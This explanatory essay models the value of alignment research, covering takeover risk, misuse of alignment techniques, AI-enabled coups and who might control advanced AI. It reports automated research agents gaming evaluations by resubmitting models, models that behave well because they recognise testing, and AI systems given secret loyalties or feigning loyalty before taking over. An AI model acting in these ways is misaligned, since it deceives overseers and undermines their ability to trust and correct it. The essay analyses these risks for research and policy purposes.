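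The researchers also asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours of Sonnet 5's work, the early version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. Sonnet 5's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

These results change the estimate of how much human researchers add. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human participants. If developers can cheaply fix any failure that has good benchmarks, a philanthropist who pays people to fix the same failures adds little. Building tests for failures that nobody can yet measure looks like a better use of human effort, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while agents search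 for methods.

### From benchmark scores to takeover probability

The study first appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, and this limit matters when deriving d from the results.

Closing 85 per cent of the deception gap in a model with about two billion parameters does not reduce the risk of an advanced AI takeover by 85 per cent. Some of the ten failures, such as social bias and hallucination, have little to do with takeover, while power seeking, deception and reward hacking are more relevant. Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection mostly affects who can direct a system, so its effect belongs in the probabilities of who controls AI or in the estimate of harm from misuse.

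We need several more numbers to convert a benchmark result into d. In the running example, m is 0.20. Suppose that half of this risk comes from failures that benchmarks can capture, that new methods remove 60 per cent of those failures in tests, that 30 per cent of the improvement carries over to situations where a takeover is possible, and that developers would have achieved four-fifths of that improvement anyway. Then d is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points. If benchmarks capture only a tenth of the risk and only a tenth of the improvement carries over, d falls to 0.024 percentage points. An experiment like this one provides evidence for the 60 per cent and a little for the share that carries over, but the modeller has to guess the other numbers.

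Several considerations favour a low estimate of the survival rate. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) on other tasks. Some failures may emerge only when agents work for days at a time. Others may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and a takeover would presumably be both. A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In their experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of being evaluated. This helps, but the check is only as good as the measure of awareness.

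*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes how apparent progress could increase danger. Even if a solution exists and no AI system sabotages the research, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then fail to align the next system while believing they had succeeded.

This could make d negative, as in the following hypothetical case. A developer plans to keep a new system under tight restrictions, with a takeover risk of 10 per cent. Releasing it freely would carry a risk of 20 per cent. New alignment work lowers the risk of free release to 18 per cent, and the results look so good that the developer lifts the restrictions. As a result, m rises from 10 to 18 per cent even though the technique works.

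The danger is greatest for research that people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues argue that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works. This is a good argument for the failures the benchmarks cover, but the team still caught its agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

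The study is good evidence that developers can cheaply reduce failures they know how to measure. It supports a positive d, because the improvements generalised beyond the tests used in training, but it is consistent with values of d that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### How alignment techniques can help misuse

No comparable experiment exists for the shift in control, so a modeller has to start from the mechanisms that could cause it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider who could misuse each of the main alignment techniques. They distinguish users, who have only the access a developer allows, from designers, who can change the system itself.

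Designers could use an obedient AGI to take power, whereas misuse by users, such as a biological attack, need not put anyone in control. So most of the shift in control probably comes from what a technique does for designers and for anyone who gets into their position.

The most widely used techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict what people prefer. They then use its predictions to train the original model. Constitutional AI works similarly but takes the feedback from an AI system. Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful and honest model is more likely to give accurate answers to someone who asks for dangerous information. Training for harmlessness works against this, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum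 and Dung argue that a model that was neither helpful nor honest would be much less dangerous to begin with.

Designers can also use these methods to instil harmful behaviour. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced the method, acknowledges that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, researchers identify the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then add those patterns while the model is running to strengthen the trait. They can weaken the trait just as easily, or make the model more inclined to seek power. The method requires access to the model's internals, so ordinary users can't use it unless the developer publishes the weights.

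Corrigibility, too, makes a system easier to repurpose. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a related tension in how agentic a system is. A less agentic system is less likely to take over, but it also cannot resist misuse on its own.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Robustness could stop users from jailbreaking a model, and since it does not aim to give the model new behaviour, it may offer no direct route to catastrophic misuse. But a perfectly robust system would also resist attempts to correct it, which would raise m if its original goals were bad. They also recommend AI control, which covers methods for limiting the damage from a system that may be working against its overseers. To prevent misuse, these methods could draw on information about who is using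 which system and for what purpose.

| Technique | How it might help misuse | Access needed for that misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training on feedback | Makes models more useful to bad actors and can instil harmful goals | Ordinary use for the first, ability to retrain for the second |
| Representation engineering | Can strengthen harmful traits as well as good ones | The model's internal activity |
| Corrigibility | Lets someone else redirect the system | Authority to correct it |
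| Robustness | No direct route, though it can make bad goals harder to correct | – |

It is also uncertain how long the alignment lasts when people's goals change. Training a model to follow any instruction suggests dynamic alignment, which is more open to misuse, while training it on a fixed set of preferences suggests static alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not say which tendency is stronger in today's methods and call for more research.

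Their evidence that people can redirect present models is strong, because cheap retraining already removes safety behaviour. The step from there to a human takeover is more speculative, as they acknowledge, and they do not estimate its size. A modeller also needs to know whether obedient AI would give a designer power not available by other means. They recommend "worst-case AI safety", research that prevents an AI takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over AI behaviour. They also want technical papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how people could misuse the results, which would give modellers at least a starting point.

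### Obedience and its alternatives

How much alignment work shifts control depends partly on what the developer aligns the AI to do. An AI that always obeys its operator gives that operator the most help in taking power. An AI trained to refuse certain requests withholds some of this help, though anyone able to retrain it can remove the refusals. Developers could also limit what any operator, including the company's own leaders, may order, and enforce those limits with safeguards that no single person can lift. A value-aligned AI might go further and oppose its operator even when no rule requires it to.

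Refusals and limits can make the shift in control positive. Suppose some work leaves m unchanged in the running example but makes AI less likely to help with a coup, and so moves one percentage point of probability from control by the small group to shared control. The gain is 0.8 × 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.004, which is more than the 0.0031 gained by removing one percentage point of takeover risk.

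Value alignment is harder to place in the equation. If the AI faithfully acts on values that a company chose for it, the company is in effect the controller, even if the AI later refuses the company's orders. If the AI works out for itself what is good, no human is the controller in the usual sense, and the modeller should add a separate outcome with its own value. The probability of that outcome depends on whether developers want to build such a system.

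### Will developers choose instruction-following?

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the people in charge of AGI projects will build AI that takes orders, because they tend to like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. The post adds that instruction-following is probably easier to achieve, which would give them a respectable reason for a choice they already preferred.

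*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes the technical case for instruction-following. It argues that developers who choose this target do not have to specify human values precisely and permanently, which nobody knows how to do. They can ask the AI to check that it has understood them, and it can help them find and correct faults in its own alignment as it becomes more capable. In a 2025 follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, the same author is less confident that the approach is easy but more confident that developers will take it, and describes it as the main alignment target in practice.

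One of several people who replied to the original prediction argued that value alignment is an obvious target, so if developers came close enough, a capable AI would see the point of good values and correct the remaining errors itself. He still agreed that order-following AI would appeal to developers and investors, and that they could build it. He therefore expected a political decision between AI that resists malicious use and AI that enables it, and thought the public would quickly choose the first once serious cybercrime was at stake. If he is right, governments could prevent much of the shift in control, at least where criminals are concerned, though they have less reason to restrict their own use.

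Another proposal was to give AI an artificial conscience that would normally defer to the user but overrule orders that would lead to catastrophe. Its proponent suggested building it into the hardware, perhaps with chips that destroy themselves if tampered with. Others answered that anyone with full control of the hardware and software could eventually remove it, and that people can already strip open models of their values with little loss of capability. On this view, the safeguard works only if developers keep the model on their own servers, where outsiders cannot modify it. Only the developer could then remove the conscience, so the arrangement protects far better against users and thieves than against the developer.

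A third commenter opposed value alignment altogether. He argued that people disagree about which values are correct and that the effects of a superintelligent system would be hard to foresee, so an AI that nobody could redirect might lock in a mistake. He accepted the case for obedience but wanted the AI to follow instructions from a broad body such as a United Nations commission. In the running example, this would move probability towards shared control.

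The post's author replied that value alignment might come later. The best outcome he could see was for good people to control an obedient AGI and use it to work out how to align a successor with human values. He also thought that even if both kinds of alignment were equally easy, many people would choose an AI that served their own wishes.

These arguments are informal, and the participants offered no data on what developers would do. But even the commenter most optimistic about value alignment accepted that developers have strong incentives to build obedient AI. It seems reasonable for a modeller to assume that successful alignment will mostly produce obedience, with refusals added where companies or governments insist on them. Whether that makes control by a small group more likely depends on who owns the systems and who can overrule the owners.

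### Setting the two effects against each other

The table below extends the earlier calculation, in which alignment work lowers takeover risk by one percentage point and moves one percentage point of conditional probability from shared control to the small group. Only m differs between the rows.

| Takeover probability (m) | Gain from lower takeover risk | Cost of the shift in control | Net effect | Shift that would cancel the gain |
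|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0031 | 0.0040 | −0.0009 | 0.78 points |
| 0.5 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 | +0.0006 | 1.24 points |
| 0.8 | 0.0031 | 0.0010 | +0.0021 | 3.10 points |

With equal changes of one point, the work breaks even when m is 38 per cent. Two people who agree on all the work's effects can therefore disagree about whether to fund it, if one puts takeover risk at 20 per cent and the other at 50 per cent.

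The result also depends on which outcome becomes less likely when control by the small group becomes more likely. If that outcome is control by the authoritarian state instead of shared control, the shift lowers expected value by only 0.8 × 0.01 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.0016. With m at 20 per cent, the work then has a net benefit of 0.0015.

Whether the result is positive or negative depends on the ratio between the two changes, not on their absolute size, so the limit of 0.78 points in the first row applies to each point of risk removed. If one researcher-year lowers m by 0.0015 points, a shift of about 0.0012 points would cancel the benefit. The ratio might be close to zero for robustness research and much higher for training that makes AI follow any instruction more reliably. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give reasons to expect this ordering, but no numbers.

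Both changes must be compared with what would have happened anyway. If there is a 90 per cent chance that companies would have developed an identical technique in time, the gain and the loss both shrink to a tenth, and the net loss falls from 0.0009 to 0.00009. The two effects can also have different counterfactuals. Suppose companies would have produced nine-tenths of the extra obedience for commercial reasons but none of the reduction in takeover risk. The funder is then responsible for the whole gain of 0.0031 but for only 0.1 points of the shift in obedience, which lowers expected value by 0.0004. The technique then has a net benefit of 0.0027 instead of a net loss.

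## Assigning probabilities to controllers

All the controller probabilities so far have been made up. Before replacing them with estimates, a modeller has to decide which controllers to list and how to tell them apart, because an estimate for "a small group" depends on what counts as a small group.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Like the outcomes in the equation, the controllers must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future. The running example has three controllers. The table below divides the same futures more finely, again with invented probabilities.

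| Controller | Futures that belong here | q |
|---|---|---|
| One person or small group | A handful of people direct the AI and nobody can overrule them, whatever office they hold | 0.15 |
| A company | Its board, managers and owners share control, and no government can overrule them | 0.05 |
| One state | One country's institutions direct the AI, and several of them have to cooperate | 0.30 |
| A coalition of states | Several governments direct the AI jointly | 0.10 |
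| Broadly shared control | People across most of the world can replace whoever directs the AI, or have comparable AI of their own | 0.30 |
| No lasting controller | Control keeps changing hands, or rivals stay too evenly matched for any of them to prevail | 0.10 |

The probabilities for the person and the company add up to the 0.2 that the running example gives to a small group. The state's probability is still 0.3, and the other three entries add up to the 0.5 for shared control. Later calculations use the three original entries. The state in the running example is authoritarian, but a democracy could also end up in control. A modeller who values the two very differently should list them separately.

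Some futures seem to fit several entries. A chief executive who alone commands a company's AI could count as a person or a company, and a president with a robot army could count as a person or a state. We can classify such cases by the smallest set of people who could direct the AI together without anyone else being able to stop them. Both examples then count as control by one person.

China shows how a future can move from one entry to another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who studies how people might use AI to seize power, pointed out in an April 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the Chinese Communist Party does not have absolute control. Soldiers might refuse a truly terrible order, and the party depends on the people who work in the economy. By the rule above, the party's control of advanced AI would count as control by one state. If its leader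 replaced the soldiers and workers with obedient machines, it would become control by one person, even if the government kept its name and flag.

The modeller also has to decide how long control must last to count as lasting. A century and ten billion years are both possible thresholds, and they lead to very different probabilities.

### Why the probabilities are conditional

The equation multiplies every q by 1−m, so each q must be a probability given no misaligned takeover. Published estimates are often overall probabilities, which a modeller has to divide by 1−m first. If m is 0.2, an overall probability of 10 per cent becomes a q of 12.5 per cent.

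Ruling out a misaligned takeover also makes it more likely that AI is easy to align, which would make it more useful to someone planning a coup. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of misaligned takeover is 5 per cent, and a small group gains control in 20 per cent of the remaining futures. If it is hard, the figures are 35 and 5 per cent. The overall takeover probability is then 20 per cent, as in the running example, but the small group's q is about 13.9 per cent, more than the 12.5 per cent we would get by averaging 20 and 5.

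A coup can also end in a misaligned takeover, as with the general whose AI systems use him only until they no longer need him. Davidson adds that such a system might first pretend to be secretly loyal to the plotter. He compares this to the conquistadors, who helped local groups against one another and then pushed their allies aside. If the modeller classifies futures by who keeps control, these futures count toward m. The chance that somebody stages a successful coup is therefore higher than the chance that a small group ends up in control.

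### Building the first system and controlling the future

A forecast of who will build the most capable AI does not directly give q. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for a US race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage. But it argues that rivals might attack the state's data centres before the project was complete, that the state might lose control of the system, and that the people directing the system might gain so much power at home that democracy would not survive.

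The assumption of a decisive advantage is itself a strong one. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and produce a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. With less powerful AI, the advantage might go to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, which may not be the country that built it first.

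Multiplying the chances of passing each barrier gives a probability of control. Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of being first, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a successful attack if it is, and a 70 per cent chance after that of keeping its own institutions in charge. Its probability of control through this route is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28. Of the remaining 22 points of its 50 per cent chance of being first, 12 go to a small group within the state, and 10 go to rivals or to having no lasting controller. Loss of control to the AI is left out because m already includes it.

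Even an unchallenged lead in AI wouldn't necessarily give a country control of the world. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson says the United States probably wouldn't dominate everyone else if it avoided a coup, because many powerful American groups are committed to democracy and trade and wouldn't want to subjugate a country like the United Kingdom. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would lower prices for other countries. A dictator could stop this competition and make every company charge as much as possible.

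Economic history also suggests that a lead could grow into dominance. Davidson told 80,000 Hours about a comparison by the researcher Carl Shulman, in which the British Empire's share of the world economy rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The United States already has about 25 per cent. The empire's output relative to everyone else's rose about 8.6-fold, from 1:99 to 8:92, and the same increase would take the American share to about 74 per cent. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that several strong economies will always balance one another.

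### How a small group could seize power

Coups already happen without AI. Davidson counts more than 400 attempts in the second half of the twentieth century, of which over 200 succeeded, mostly in countries that were not mature democracies. On AXRP he explains them with Naunihal Singh's theory, from *Seizing Power*, that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win because they want to avoid fighting one another. Plotters capture a radio station, announce that the army supports them, and rely on nobody contradicting the claim. A minority can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government.

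But the new rulers still need soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed back power. Mass strikes and mutinies stop being effective once AI and robots can fully replace the people a ruler depends on. If AI only assists human soldiers and officials, the ruler still needs their cooperation.

Davidson describes three routes to power. One is a military coup, in which the plotters gain control of an existing army. He expects armies to automate because human soldiers will eventually be slower and less effective than machines. Designers might program robot soldiers to obey every order from the head of state, including illegal ones. Whoever has the best AI might also hack the military's systems. Or the systems might have secret loyalties, appearing to follow the law but serving one person when an opportunity arises. A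 coup might not need a fully automated army. If a tenth of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that could be enough.

Secret loyalties could start inside an AI company long before any army used its products. Today hundreds of people help build a leading model, and any of them might notice interference. If obedient AI did the research, one person could order it to make the next model loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to the systems it built. Davidson also estimates that with only 1 per cent of the computing power used to develop the AI, a company leader could run the equivalent of a million very capable people working on plans to seize power.

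Another route, which Davidson calls self-built hard power, is for a group to build weapons and economic power outside the army, then overthrow the government. The remaining route is autocratisation, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power, as happened in Venezuela. AI could replace officials who would have resisted. A leader with exclusive access to the best systems would also have better political strategy and propaganda than his opponents. Autocratisation could begin with today's technology, because governments can already use AI for surveillance. But Davidson thinks absolute control by one person would require much more powerful systems.

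### The sceptics' case

Rob Wiblin interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours and raised several objections, many of which Davidson found partly convincing. One was that business leaders and politicians in settled democracies may not be willing to stage a coup. Davidson replied that people rarely think seriously about something they have no chance of achieving, and that someone could reach the point of a coup through many small steps that each seemed justified. Another was that conspirators might betray one another, though a person with secretly loyal AI might not need conspirators. A third was that other countries might intervene, but Davidson gave this little weight because they rarely manage to restore democracy after coups, even in weak states without nuclear weapons.

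The rest of society will also have AI. If the public can use models almost as good as the plotters', it can ask them about threats to democracy and how to prevent them. Davidson replies that companies might release their models six or twelve months late, which could be a large gap if AI research were speeding up. Politicians might also ignore the models' advice.

He raises a technical difficulty of his own on AXRP. A general-purpose model would probably not control every drone and robot directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems and place a hidden loyalty in all of them, while contractors and security officials checked the designs. He doesn't know whether this would be possible.

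Davidson is most convinced by the objection that power is widely distributed today, and almost everyone who has some would lose it in a coup. Employees, legislators, generals and rival companies therefore all have a reason to insist on safeguards while they still can, and Davidson thinks they will probably succeed. Automated armies could even be more resistant to coups than human ones, if designers made them refuse to help any small group seize power. This is a good reason to put the probability of control by a small group well below one half. The argument is weaker for secret loyalties, which someone might build into AI systems before anyone was looking for them.

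### Published probabilities

| Estimate by | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, April 2025 | A tiny group seizes control of the United States | Unwilling to say below 1% |
| Davidson, July 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | About 10% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | An AI-enabled coup in the United States, no period given | About 10% |
| Garfinkel, 2021 | A substantially smaller share of people live in a proper democracy in 1,000 years, if people still largely govern themselves | About 80% |
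| A forum commenter | A global dictatorship is permanent, lasting over 10 billion years | About 0.0001% |
| The person who asked that commenter | The same | About 5% |
| Another forum commenter | Gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power with loss of democracy | About 40% |

The July estimate comes from *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. The Cognitive Revolution reissued it with a transcript as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Davidson added that existing political trends would give a risk of about 2 per cent without AI. He said there was a risk in the next five years but gave no number.

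On AXRP he called his 10 per cent "very made up" and said that his probability of AI takeover was about the same. He justified the figure by pointing to two uncertain steps: a powerful person has to try something egregious, and it has to work. At 40 per cent each, these give 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly in the same range. He then wondered whether to add the chances of a coup by a company and a coup by the government. If the two were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 19 per cent.

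Davidson's figure covers only the United States, so it is not yet a controller probability. Suppose m is also 10 per cent, no coup leads to a misaligned takeover, and half of American coups give the plotters lasting control of the world's advanced AI. The small group's q from this route is then 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 5.6 per cent. This calculation is not Davidson's, and the "half" is invented. It also leaves out coups in other countries, including China and Russia, which Davidson thinks are at very large risk in the long run because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

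The 40 per cent estimate is even harder to use. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to AI systems little by little, perhaps without anyone seizing power, so the estimate combines futures in which a few people are in control with futures in which nobody is.

### How long control has to last

The 80 per cent forecast comes from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) argues that democracy has been common for only a short part of history and that automation could reverse its rise, because elites have less reason to share power with people whose labour they no longer need. Garfinkel gave a "4-in-5" chance that the share of people living under a proper democracy will be substantially lower in a thousand years than today, assuming that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves.

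Garfinkel's condition is similar to the absence of a misaligned takeover, but narrower. It includes futures in which advanced AI defers to people's wishes, but excludes those in which a well-aligned AI makes the important decisions or people have changed beyond recognition. In reply to questions, he said that he had not thought the number through very rigorously. He also said that fewer democracies would not necessarily mean a dystopia.

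Garfinkel's forecast and the forum estimate of one in a million are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A hundred separate dictatorships would satisfy Garfinkel's forecast, and so would a world where democracy collapsed in 2900 and recovered in 3100. The forum estimate was for a single dictatorship over at least 80 per cent of the resources controlled by any civilisation originating on Earth, lasting more than ten billion years.

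A simple calculation shows how much the period matters. If a global dictatorship has already arisen and has the same small chance of collapsing every year, that chance has to be about 1.4 in a billion for the regime to have a one-in-a-million chance of lasting ten billion years. Such a regime would be almost certain to last a thousand years. For a 5 per cent chance of lasting ten billion years, the annual chance of collapse has to be about 0.3 in a billion. The two commenters' answers differ by a factor of 50,000, but in this calculation their annual risks differ by less than a factor of five.

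Neither commenter reasoned this way, and the annual risk would probably not stay constant. The one who guessed 5 per cent thought AI might make a regime permanent. The other expected the world to keep changing whatever people do now, and said he could not tell which form of government would be better so far in the future. Differing definitions therefore explain much of the gap between 80 per cent and one in a million, but not why the two commenters disagreed, since they were answering the same question.

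Requiring control to last ten billion years is too strict for most models. A dictatorship that lasted 500 years could still determine what happened afterwards, for example by settling other planets with its supporters. A modeller could count control as lasting if it continues for a century, and include the chance of later recovery in the value of that future.

### Evidence about concentration

Today's AI industry provides some evidence about who might control advanced AI. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while serving one more customer costs very little. Companies' models are also fairly similar. These conditions favour a natural monopoly, in which one supplier serves the whole market, and he notes that only TSMC can still manufacture the most advanced chips. This suggests that a company, or whoever can command it, might end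 up in control. The evidence is weak because, as Davidson acknowledges, the same conditions could leave several developers in business.

In the July interview he named two gaps to watch, one between the leading AI companies and the other between their models and open-source ones, which outsiders can run themselves. If the lead changes hands often and open models are close behind, probability shifts from control by any single company toward shared control or no lasting controller. Staff who move between companies have a similar effect, because they take ideas with them.

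But the first company to automate AI research could turn a slight lead into a large one within a year. Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies have built but not released. And someone who has a copy of a model may not have enough computing power to run millions of copies.

Suppose a modeller thinks that a long, unbroken lead for one company is twice as likely in futures where a company ends up in control as in other futures. Seeing such a lead would raise the company's q from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. Evidence that is only slightly more likely in those futures should raise q much less.

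It is less clear how government involvement should change the probabilities. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, though a recommendation is only weak evidence that such a project will happen. At the end of that year, Katzke and Futerman judged that the idea of a race had not yet influenced American military and industrial policy much. A national project would make control by a state more likely and control by a company less likely, but it could also help a president who wanted to stage a coup.

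Regulation could make control by either a company or a small group less likely. In July 2025 Davidson thought the risk of a coup was high, in large part because he saw almost no interest in regulating AI companies in the United States and only weak constraints on the president. Any move towards effective oversight since then would be a reason to lower his estimate. On AXRP he said that a very carefully designed national project could carry less risk than the status quo, and that several regulated projects would probably carry less still. The modeller therefore needs to consider who can overrule the people running a project, as well as whether the government is involved.

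### Checking the numbers

The probabilities must add up to one after every change. If a modeller raises the small group from 0.2 to 0.35 in the running example, the other two probabilities must total 0.65 instead of 0.8. Keeping them in their original ratio gives the authoritarian state about 0.24 and shared control about 0.41. But if the modeller made the change because a dictator seems more likely to capture the state, most of the extra probability should come from the authoritarian state's share.

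It also helps to estimate the same probability again by dividing the futures differently. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that private companies lead when AI becomes powerful enough to replace soldiers and officials, and a 40 per cent chance that a government project does. If a small group gains control in 15 per cent of the private cases and 25 per cent of the government ones, the total probability that a small group gains control is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19, compared with 0.15 in the table of six controllers. The modeller should look for a reason for the difference, such as having forgotten coups by heads of state the first time, and report both figures if there isn't one.

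Assigning equal probabilities is not a neutral starting point, because each probability depends on how many controllers are listed. The same state would get one third on a list of three controllers and one sixth on a list of six.

Finally, each probability needs a range. Given how rough Davidson's estimates are, 5 to 35 per cent would be a reasonable range for control by a small group, and nobody knows enough to justify a single figure such as 17 per cent. The probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot all be at the top of their ranges. The modeller should therefore write down a few complete sets of probabilities and note the beliefs that would justify each set.

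## Valuing the future under each human controller

Each controller on the list also needs a conditional value. The running example assigns 0.6 to broadly shared control, 0.3 to an authoritarian state and 0.1 to a small group. Like the probabilities, these values are invented. To replace them, a modeller has to decide what the scale measures and then estimate what each controller would do with very powerful AI that obeyed it.

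### Setting the scale

In the running example, a future with nothing of value scores 0, the best realistic future scores 1, and negative scores are allowed. If the scale stopped at 0, permanent mass torture would score no worse than extinction, which would hide one of the main reasons to care who controls AI. Scores can also go below −1. If someone thinks the worst future would be ten times as bad as the best would be good, they would give it −10.

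The top of the scale is harder to set. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a hypothetical "Earthly Utopia" in which civilisation lasts ten billion years, almost everyone has a better life than anyone has had so far, and nobody ever uses resources from outside the solar system. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their descendants on Earth would score this close to 1. Someone who wants all reachable resources put to good use, and thinks value adds up across solar systems, would call it a catastrophe, because if other stars could support a billion equally good civilisations, Earthly Utopia would score about one in a billion.

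This choice can reverse the ranking of controllers. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the resource score is the share of reachable resources that the controller uses, multiplied by the value it gets from each unit as a fraction of the value from the best possible use.

| Controller | Welfare of people on Earth | Share of resources used | Value per unit | Resource score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
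| A democracy that never leaves the solar system | 0.9 | Almost 0 | 0.9 | Almost 0 |
| An authoritarian state that settles other galaxies | 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One ruler who lets others debate how to use the resources | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The democracy is best for welfare on Earth and worst by the resource score. A modeller who cares about both can give each a weight. The democracy ranks first if welfare on Earth gets more than 37.5 per cent of the weight, and the single ruler ranks first if it gets less. The weights have to be the same for every controller.

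### How good a Chinese-led future might be

Another essay on the forum compares American and Chinese control of the far future. Its author supports the United States but thinks some common objections to the Chinese Communist Party matter less in the long run than they seem to. One is the persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs. In a future with trillions of people, the author expects nearly everyone under the party's rule to be culturally Han Chinese, partly because the state may have brutally assimilated its minorities. Persecution would then affect a tiny share of all lives. Repression might also ease, because a government that everyone knows is unbeatable has less to fear from dissent. And superintelligent AI might run a planned economy well enough to avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward.

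The author therefore tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high. This depends on a broadly utilitarian outlook, and the author acknowledges that this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy, diversity or human rights for their own sake.

The case against Chinese control is mostly that it would make moral progress less likely. Over recent centuries, people have come to give more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities, animals and future generations. The author has the impression that most of this change began in the West and that liberal societies are better at taking strange new ideas seriously. If the best future looks very different from anything people now want, a society that permits argument has a better chance of finding it. Power in a party-led future would probably stay with one or a few leaders, who might never look for such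 a future.

The author blames the system of government, not Chinese culture, and points out that Taiwan shares much of that culture but does far better on pluralism and institutional innovation. The comparison is useful, but the claim about the origins of moral progress is still an impression.

The essay gives no numbers, and the size of the difference it implies between Chinese and American control depends on the choice of scale. If the scale measured the average person's welfare, values of 0.7 for China and 0.8 for the United States would fit the essay's argument. If it measured the use of all future resources, 0.02 and 0.1 would fit just as well, and American control would be five times as good as Chinese control.

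### Whether American control would stay democratic

The argument for American control assumes that the country's institutions survive. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay about the danger of dogmatic and violent movements gaining control of AI, thinks that by default they won't. He argues that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence, whoever commands the AI will decide what happens. That could be a chief executive or a company board, so the result would be a dictatorship or an oligarchy. He adds that the government may take some control before a company can use AI to prevent it.

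One reader of *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026) similarly objected that people imagine "democracy" in charge of American AI, when the actual controller would be whoever held power at the time. Presidents and party leaders have both reached the top by wanting power, and either might use AI to keep it.

The rule for classifying controllers handles this objection, because "the United States wins" covers several entries on the list and each needs its own value. Suppose American control is worth 0.5 if democratic institutions survive and 0.1 if a small group captures them, while Chinese party rule is worth 0.3. An American victory then has the higher expected value if the chance of capture is below 50 per cent. But one man could also take over the party's institutions. If the chance of that were 50 per cent and his rule were also worth 0.1, a Chinese victory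 would be worth 0.2 and the threshold would rise to 75 per cent.

So the comparison depends largely on which country is more likely to end up controlled by a small group. In a 2025 discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, several people favoured the United States because its courts, free press, non-profits and voters who can change the government could obstruct anyone who tried to use an early AGI to concentrate power. They also thought the world would be more likely to hear about reckless decisions there.

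Others in the discussion were more worried about who would share in the wealth. One participant expected China to distribute the proceeds of AGI more equally, because American productivity growth over the past fifty years had enriched the very wealthy while workers' wages stagnated. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has preferred to stimulate the economy by investing in national strength instead of helping households. They thought America could change direction at an election if AGI transformed ordinary people's economic position, whereas China might keep its present course. This is a good reply, provided that elections still matter when AGI arrives.

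The person who started the discussion was a citizen of neither country and asked what life would be like for a foreigner under each. Most people in the world are also citizens of neither. A modeller who counts everyone's welfare should therefore put less weight on how a state treats its own citizens and more on how it treats people who have no vote there.

Liberal states have a mixed record by this measure. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian scholar pointed to the anti-communist killings of 1965 and 1966, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence, and in which between 500,000 and a million people died. A co-author agreed that the United States was substantially responsible, but argued that such operations violated liberal principles and relied on secrecy. The co-author added that the press, courts and elections allow democracies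 to recognise and correct their crimes. Another reader replied that communists also say their atrocities betrayed their principles.

The ability to correct mistakes is an advantage, even if correction came too late for the people killed in Indonesia. A small group that took control would remove that ability, so it should raise the value only of democratic control, not of every future in which an American is in charge.

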